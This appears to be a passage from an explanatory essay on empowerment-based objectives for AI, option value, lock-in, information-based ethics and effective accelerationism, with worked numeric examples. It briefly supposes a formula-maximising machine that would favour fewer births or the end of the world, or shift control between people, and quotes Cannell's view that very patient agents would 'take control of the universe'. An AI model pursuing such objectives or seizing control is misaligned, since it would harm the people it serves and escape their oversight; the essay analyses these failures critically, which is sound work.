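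They also describe a more cautious use of the formula, in which an assistant serves its own user but takes only actions that are not expected to reduce long-term power below its present level. In Disempower-Grid, this rule could restrain an assistant without making it serve two people equally. The rule would still permit some harm to a bystander if other people gained enough.

### Who is on the list?

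The formula adds up the power of each person on a list that someone has to write. A machine would treat anyone missing from the list the same way it treats the boxes. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that very large settings will raise difficulties about who counts as human and about population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people.

Their model uses a fixed list of people. If a designer updated it as people were born and died, every birth would lower the score, because each new person adds a positive amount to the sum and the score falls as the sum grows. Two people with ten attainable goals each give a score P of 2.32 bits when ξ is 1, and a third person with ten goals lowers it to 1.74. A death would raise the score by removing someone from the sum. Keeping the dead on the list with no power avoids that, but also listing future people with no power until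 they are born would give the machine a reason to ensure that they were all born.

Time raises the same problem, because each further step adds to a sum that the machine is designed to keep small. Suppose one person always has two attainable goals, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and γᵣ is 0.99, so each step counts 99% as much as the one before. If this continues forever, L is −5.64 bits. If the model stops after one step, L is 1 bit, so the machine would score the end of the world higher. To prevent this, the designer has to represent the end of humanity as a state that continues forever with nobody able to do anything, which gives an L of −6.64 bits, lower than if the person lives on. The value of γᵣ determines how much later generations count.

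Another choice is how much less the powerful should count. Someone who goes from 1,000 attainable goals to 500 loses one bit of power, and so does someone who goes from two to one. With ξ at 1, the second loss counts 500 times as much, and as a person's power grows without limit, their weight falls to zero. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. A powerful person's ability to help others still counts, but only through the power those others gain.

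The formula also treats power over other people like any other power. Suppose Ben can lock or unlock each of two doors in his house, which gives him four attainable goals, while Ann has only one. With ξ at 1, the sum is 1.25. If a machine gives Ann control of one of Ben's doors, each of them has two goals and the sum falls to 1, so the machine would make this change. Heitzig and Potham leave people's influence over one another to future work. A designer could remove from Ann's list any goals that concern other people, but the same rule would exclude a parent's goal of keeping a child away from a busy road.

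## Should a civilisation aim to keep its connection to the future?

A civilisation that doesn't know what is valuable has good reason to keep many futures possible and let later people choose between them. Keeping an informational connection to the future is a different aim, because that connection can be strongest when later people have no choice.

### The case for leaving the choice to later people

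People have often felt certain they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that we should aim for *viatopia* rather than try to design a final destination. Viatopia is a stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager with no career plan can still tell that a good education will help.

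MacAskill adapts Rawls's primary goods to whole societies. Almost any future is easier to reach with material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia would also keep a wide range of futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. One version is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Toby Ord suggested earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe and then debate what a good life is.

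Extinction would end that debate and remove every option. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. On this view, the loss includes everything that later people might have become or discovered.

Survival could be worth having even for someone who doubts that the future will be good. Suppose the future has an even chance of being worth +10 or −10, and extinction is worth zero. The average value of survival is then zero, the same as extinction. But if later people could find out which future they were heading for, and stop if it was the bad one, the average would rise to 5. That increase is the *option value* of surviving long enough to learn.

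Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. If later people can be relied on to choose well, their existence is nearly all that the present needs to secure. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a counterexample. Terrorists could soon make a weapon that kills everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. The effect of any such choice has two parts:

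impact = (P − P₀)K₀ + P(K − K₀)

Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, can recommend an action that lowers the expected value of the future. Suppose a world government would raise that probability from 99% to 100%, but lower the average value of a future without catastrophe from 100 to 95. Maxipok recommends the government because it raises the probability. But if a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value falls from 99 to 95, since the higher probability adds 1 and the less valuable future subtracts 5.

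Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly every surviving civilisation eventually reached the best future. Forethought doubts this, because an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to learn it. It recommends keeping some decisions open by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and by temporarily banning anyone from settling space or acquiring resources there.

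### Measuring the connection

One could try to define "keeping a connection to the future" precisely with the tools used for empowerment. The *informational connection* would be the mutual information between the present state of the world, S₀, and its state t generations later, Sₜ. It measures how much someone could learn about our world by examining the later one.

In a chain of generations, this quantity can only stay the same or fall. Suppose each generation affects later ones only through the state it leaves to the next. The information that S₀ carries about the next two states together can be written in two ways:

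I(S₀; S₁, S₂) = I(S₀; S₁) + I(S₀; S₂ | S₁)

I(S₀; S₁, S₂) = I(S₀; S₂) + I(S₀; S₁ | S₂)

The last term of the first line is zero, because anyone who knows S₁ learns nothing more about S₂ from S₀. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(S₀; S₂) = I(S₀; S₁) − I(S₀; S₁ | S₂)

Mutual information is never negative, so the grandchildren's world cannot contain more information about the present than the children's world does. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it also applies to every later step.

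For example, suppose people set a lamp on or off by tossing a fair coin, and each later generation sets its own lamp to match its parents' lamp but makes a mistake 1% of the time. The chance that the lamp differs from the original after n generations is

eₙ = (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2

and the remaining connection is 1 − H(eₙ) bits. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, the lamp still matches the original 57% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time anyway, so only 0.013 bits of the original bit remain.

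Spare copies slow the loss. If each generation keeps three lamps, copies each one separately, and then resets all three to match the majority, a mistake survives only when at least two copies go wrong, which has about a 0.03% chance of happening per generation.

| Generations | Connection with one lamp | Connection with three lamps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0.996 bits |
| 10 | 0.56 bits | 0.97 bits |
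| 100 | 0.013 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.23 bits |

With five lamps, 0.99 bits would remain after 100 generations.

### Perfect copies leave no choice

If nobody ever makes a mistake, the whole bit survives forever, but the hundredth generation has no say over its own lamp. If that generation instead chooses its lamp's setting without regard to what its ancestors did, it has one bit of influence and the connection falls to zero.

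The same conflict arises for any number of features. Let P be the present state, F the future state, and C the choices that later people make. Together, P and C cannot tell anyone more about F than there is to know, so

I(P; F) + I(C; F | P) ≤ H(F)

The first term is the connection to the present, and the second is the effective influence of later people beyond what the present already determines. With ten lamps, F contains at most ten bits, so if the present determines seven of them, later people can determine at most three.

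If later people had a working switch and freely decided to leave the lamp as they found it, the connection and their potential empowerment would each be one bit. If there were a one in ten chance that they would change the lamp, the connection would be only 0.53 bits, and removing their switch would restore it to one. A civilisation that maximised the connection would therefore have reason to remove the switch, while one that maximised the empowerment of later generations would have to leave it working.

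A strong connection doesn't mean that later people share our values. If every generation did exactly the opposite of its parents, the connection would be perfect. A weak connection can also be good. Suppose that careful debate led every society to the same correct view of ethics, whatever it believed at the start. Nobody could then work out a society's original values from its final ones, so the connection between them would be zero. MacAskill hopes for something close to this, in which better arguments win.

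### How long could a lock-in last?

*Lock-in* occurs when some feature of civilisation becomes fixed for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines the moment of lock-in as the point when uncertainty about the long-run state of an important feature falls sharply, leaving a much smaller set of outcomes with a significant probability. *Value lock-in* occurs when everyone with power holds values from such a reduced set and is very unlikely to adopt others.

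Past attempts to make a regime permanent have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Foreign armies, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion have brought down governments, but Forethought argues that these causes may not always apply. A world government would have no foreign enemies. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, ran the army and the civil service, no official could desert. Such systems would not age, although ageing may matter less than one might expect. An unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Forethought, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

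A civilisation can preserve its records with a more efficient version of the spare lamps. When errors are independent, the chance that they corrupt most copies of a digital record falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient error-correcting codes can achieve any desired reliability for long records while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. Keeping copies in many places protects against earthquakes and fires, which damage everything at one site. A civilisation could also store whole minds and ask them how its founding values apply to cases the founders never imagined.

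Even if the record is copied perfectly, the systems acting on it may not keep the same goals, because they have to learn about a changing world. Forethought suggests restarting an unchanged copy of the original mind for each important decision, or giving many copies the evidence in different orders and having them vote. An institution that feared change enough could ban the ideas that might cause it, and so halt philosophy altogether.

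Forethought is most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Apart from the risk of meeting aliens, Forethought thinks a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible. These judgements about feasibility assume that someone first works out how to give AI systems the intended goals, and that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. The arguments about copying data are much stronger than those about goals, where Forethought admits it cannot rule out every source of drift.

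Some stability is useful even to people who want change. A society might preserve basic rights, or the rule that people can vote out their government, while leaving everything else open. Forethought considers it plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. This would preserve later people's ability to make their own choices, but it would also restrict them, because they could not choose to abolish the vote.

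### Which differences count?

The lamp's connection fades because random mistakes enter from outside the model. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the universe leaves nothing outside. Each complete state leads to exactly one later state and comes from exactly one earlier one. Anyone who knew the later state in full could therefore work out the present state exactly, and at every time t

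I(S₀; Sₜ) = H(S₀)

The connection never changes, whether civilisation flourishes, burns its libraries or dies out.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post on thermodynamics, uses billiards to show how a record of the past can survive in principle but be useless in practice. On a table without friction, reversing the motion of every ball would run a shot backwards. On a real table, the cloth slows the balls and warms up slightly, so the shot could run backwards only if the atoms of the cloth gave the energy back in just the right way. Those atoms still hold a record of the shot, but no player could read it.

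The connection can be lost only in a *coarse-grained* description, one that ignores some differences between states. Suppose a world contains a lamp and a speck of dust, each of which starts in one of two positions at random. Every century, the laws of physics swap the two positions. The complete state always keeps both bits of information about the original state. The lamp's position alone contains no information about where the lamp started after one century, but a full bit after two. This rise doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the lamp's future depends on the dust as well as on the lamp.

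The answer therefore depends on what counts as connection. If every readable mark counts, a civilisation could engrave a trillion random binary digits on durable plates and gain a trillion bits of connection, far more than it would gain by preserving its constitution. A second trillion digits would add as much again, just as independent switches add to an agent's empowerment. The measured connection would stay the same even after the last person had died. Excluding the plates requires a criterion for which information matters, and several philosophers have tried to provide one.

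### Valuing information itself

Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye want an ethics that any intelligent being could adopt, including machines and extraterrestrials. In *Universal Ethics*, they value *organised complexity* rather than the number of bits, and they measure this complexity by logical depth. The logical depth of a string of digits is how long the shortest computer program that produces the string takes to run. The length of that program is a separate quantity, the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

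| A million digits | Shortest program | Running time (logical depth) |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Short | Short |
| Random | Long, because it must list the digits | Short |
| The start of π | Short | Long |

The engraved plates would therefore be worth very little, while living things, symphonies and scientific theories would be worth a great deal because they result from long histories of trial and selection. Vidal and Delahaye draw three imperatives from this: to preserve organised complexity, to increase it, and to support whatever preserves and increases it. A civilisation that followed them would protect endangered species, build libraries and pay for research. It would care most about the last copy of anything, since two identical books together have about the same depth as one.

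Vidal and Delahaye accept that their theory, strictly applied, seems to value a genius above an average person. They avoid that conclusion by arguing that equal rights fit better with democracy and make society work better. They believe democracies are better than totalitarian societies at preserving and creating complexity, but say that totalitarian societies should be preferred if the reverse were true. Happiness matters in their theory because it helps people survive and create. The theory is also difficult to apply because no program can calculate logical depth in general, so a civilisation could only estimate it.

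Luciano Floridi's *information ethics* starts from objects instead of a measure. Anything we can describe as a body of information, from a person to a painting or a database, has at least a weak claim to exist and flourish. Floridi uses "entropy" to mean the destruction or corruption of such objects, which differs from Shannon's use of the word. He argues that people should avoid causing entropy, prevent it, remove it, and help informational objects to flourish. A civilisation that followed this ethics would act as a caretaker and need a reason before destroying anything. The theory gives little help when two claims conflict, because it doesn't specify how much more a person matters than a database. Vidal and Delahaye prefer logical depth partly because it doesn't depend on what information means.

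*Information Utilitarianism* (Heyman, 2021) proposes valuing happiness by how much information it would take to describe all happy experiences together. Ordinary utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, so a powerful machine following it might fill the universe with copies of one perfectly happy being. Under Heyman's measure, two experiences that each take 100 bits to describe and share 90 of them count as 110 bits instead of 200. An exact copy adds almost nothing, so a civilisation using this measure would protect different cultures and species and help them to be happy in different ways.

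The same discount applies to suffering. Heyman admits that a torture victim would take no comfort in learning that someone else was being tortured in a very similar way. If a million people suffered identically, the theory would count them as little more than one. One could discount repeated happiness and count all suffering in full, but that would require a concern for those who suffer that is not part of the information measure.

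*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, a forum post responding to Cannell, proposes maximising the diversity of states in the universe over its whole past and future. Its author hopes that this would lead a powerful machine to protect ecosystems, because they produce forms that could not arise any other way. The machine would have to check that each action did not destroy more possibilities than it created. However, this objective would also count a new kind of misery as added diversity.

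| Aim | What a civilisation would do | A difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Informational connection | Copy its records faithfully and prevent change | Random digits that outlast humanity |
| Organised complexity | Protect and create things that took a long time to develop | A genius compared with an average person |
| Floridi's information ethics | Avoid destroying anything without a good reason | A person compared with a database |
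| Information utilitarianism | Make varied beings happy in varied ways | A million people suffering identically |
| Diversity of states | Protect ecosystems and keep new forms appearing | A new kind of misery |

### Growth as an aim

Writers on the far future often use information processing to estimate what a civilisation could achieve. In *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, Ćirković and Radujkov call it the most important property of intelligence. They calculate that a civilisation could process up to about 7 × 10⁶⁹ bits for each planetary system like ours, if it could turn all the matter there into usable energy. This is a physical limit, and they don't claim that reaching it would be good.

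Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation with almost any goal benefits from being able to process more information, because happiness needs minds, and knowledge needs calculation and storage. They treat information as a means to those goals and do not assume that it is valuable in itself.

This still leads to enormous expansion. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The universe is cooling, so the same energy will eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation that wanted to maximise computation would spread quickly to secure raw materials, then do almost nothing for over a trillion years.

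The waiting civilisation resembles the robot that stays in the lobby because entering any room would reduce its options. It does have a reason to stop waiting, because the temperature has a minimum and the civilisation's machines and records slowly decay. But billions of generations who might have lived in the meantime would not exist, or would exist only much later. Whether that is a loss depends on what one values. The amount of computation cannot settle it, because a computer uses the same energy to erase a bit whether it is running a happy life or counting to a large number.

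*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, makes growth a more direct aim. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which the movement's pseudonymous founder Beff Jezos published in 2022, bases e/acc on thermodynamics. Living things take in free energy, the kind that can do work, and turn it into waste heat. According to the *Notes*, physics makes futures in which more energy is converted this way exponentially more likely, and evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all examples of this tendency. The *Notes* conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy. These civilisations need not be human, because the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

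The *Notes* also contain an argument for keeping options open. Jezos prefers markets to central control because markets try many approaches at once, and because a society with little variety adapts badly when conditions change. This is a reasonable case for experiment, even for someone who rejects the physics, but it doesn't show that growth should be the purpose of the experiments. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, notes complaints that the movement is unclear about what it wants, and quotes a supporter who tells people to build something hard because "Existence will take care of the rest."

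The physics comes from Jeremy England, who compared how likely a system is to end up in each of two states. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's equation but not the conclusions e/acc draws from it. The amount of energy a system turns into heat is only one of the equation's four terms. The others involve how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how much the heat varies between possible paths. A patch of ground turns sunlight into heat at about the same rate with or without a tree, so the heat term doesn't favour the tree. Mercury receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. The equation also assumes an outside source of energy, which the universe as a whole doesn't appear to have.

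Even if the physics were right, it would not show what anyone should do. An example from the same post is that nature also produced high infant mortality, and people were right to reduce it. Nobody would need to support the tendency towards growth if it were as strong as gravity, and if people can resist it, they need a reason not to.

The two thermodynamic arguments also support opposite plans. The *Notes* describe turning free energy into entropy faster as "more optimal", while a civilisation that wanted the most computation would save its energy until the universe was colder. We can use physics to work out how much energy each plan would use, but choosing between them requires a view about what the energy is for.

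Growth matters most if twice the resources always produce about twice the value, which many people would deny. Forethought describes a future in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily, with little suffering and a healthy natural world. It reports the common intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving this up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of extinction. On that view, a civilisation could achieve most of what is worth having without spreading through the galaxy.

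Cannell defends a more growth-friendly view in a comment on *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*. Cannell had argued for empowerment on the grounds that very patient agents would have much the same plans whatever their goals, and now sums up those plans as "take control of the universe." This argument is the strongest reason to suspect that keeping options open leads to growth, but it depends on giving the present no extra weight and having no objection to how the agent gains control.

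### When people use their options badly

The earlier calculation of option value assumed that people in a bad future could stop it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post about the risk of extreme suffering, argues that they usually could not, because if they were able and willing to reflect, cooperate and change course, their future would probably not be so bad.

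Suppose people still have the option to stop the good futures, where they need it least, but can stop only one in ten of the bad ones. The average value of survival then falls from 5 to 0.5. If the bad futures are also slightly worse than the good ones are good, at −12 instead of −10, the average is −0.4.

The post collects similar arguments from several writers. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz point out that people moral enough to decide against settling space would probably have settled it fairly well. Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if people spread through space before reflecting together, the distances between them could make later cooperation very difficult. Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from accidents that pass a point of no return, not from carefully considered decisions. Gloor still accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not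 overwhelmingly, more important. These arguments don't imply that people should welcome extinction, and the post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

Reflection may not be enough either. One commenter on the post argues that people could think carefully and still choose to punish outsiders severely, or accept terrible suffering in exchange for other benefits. On this view, the case for option value is strongest when the person keeping the options open will also use them. A civilisation leaves its options to strangers, some of whom will have power over others.

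Keeping a connection to the future can also conflict with justice. Where children's incomes depend heavily on their grandparents' wealth, knowing who was rich two generations ago reveals a lot about who is rich now. Inherited inequality is therefore a strong informational connection to the past, and a society that gave every child the same chances would weaken it. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill worries that rules set by the first space settlers could determine who may use other worlds, and carry today's inequalities far into the future.

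MacAskill's definition of viatopia avoids some of these problems because it doesn't count options. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with many options that it would probably misuse fails the test, while one with fewer options and better judgement may pass. But applying the test requires some view of which outcomes are good, a question people hoped to leave to later generations.

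A reader of MacAskill's essay asks whether humanity should keep its options open forever, in case a future that seems excellent is really narrow. That would guard against a permanent mistake, but it would also rule out anything that needs a lasting commitment, including a permanent ban on weapons that could end every option at once.
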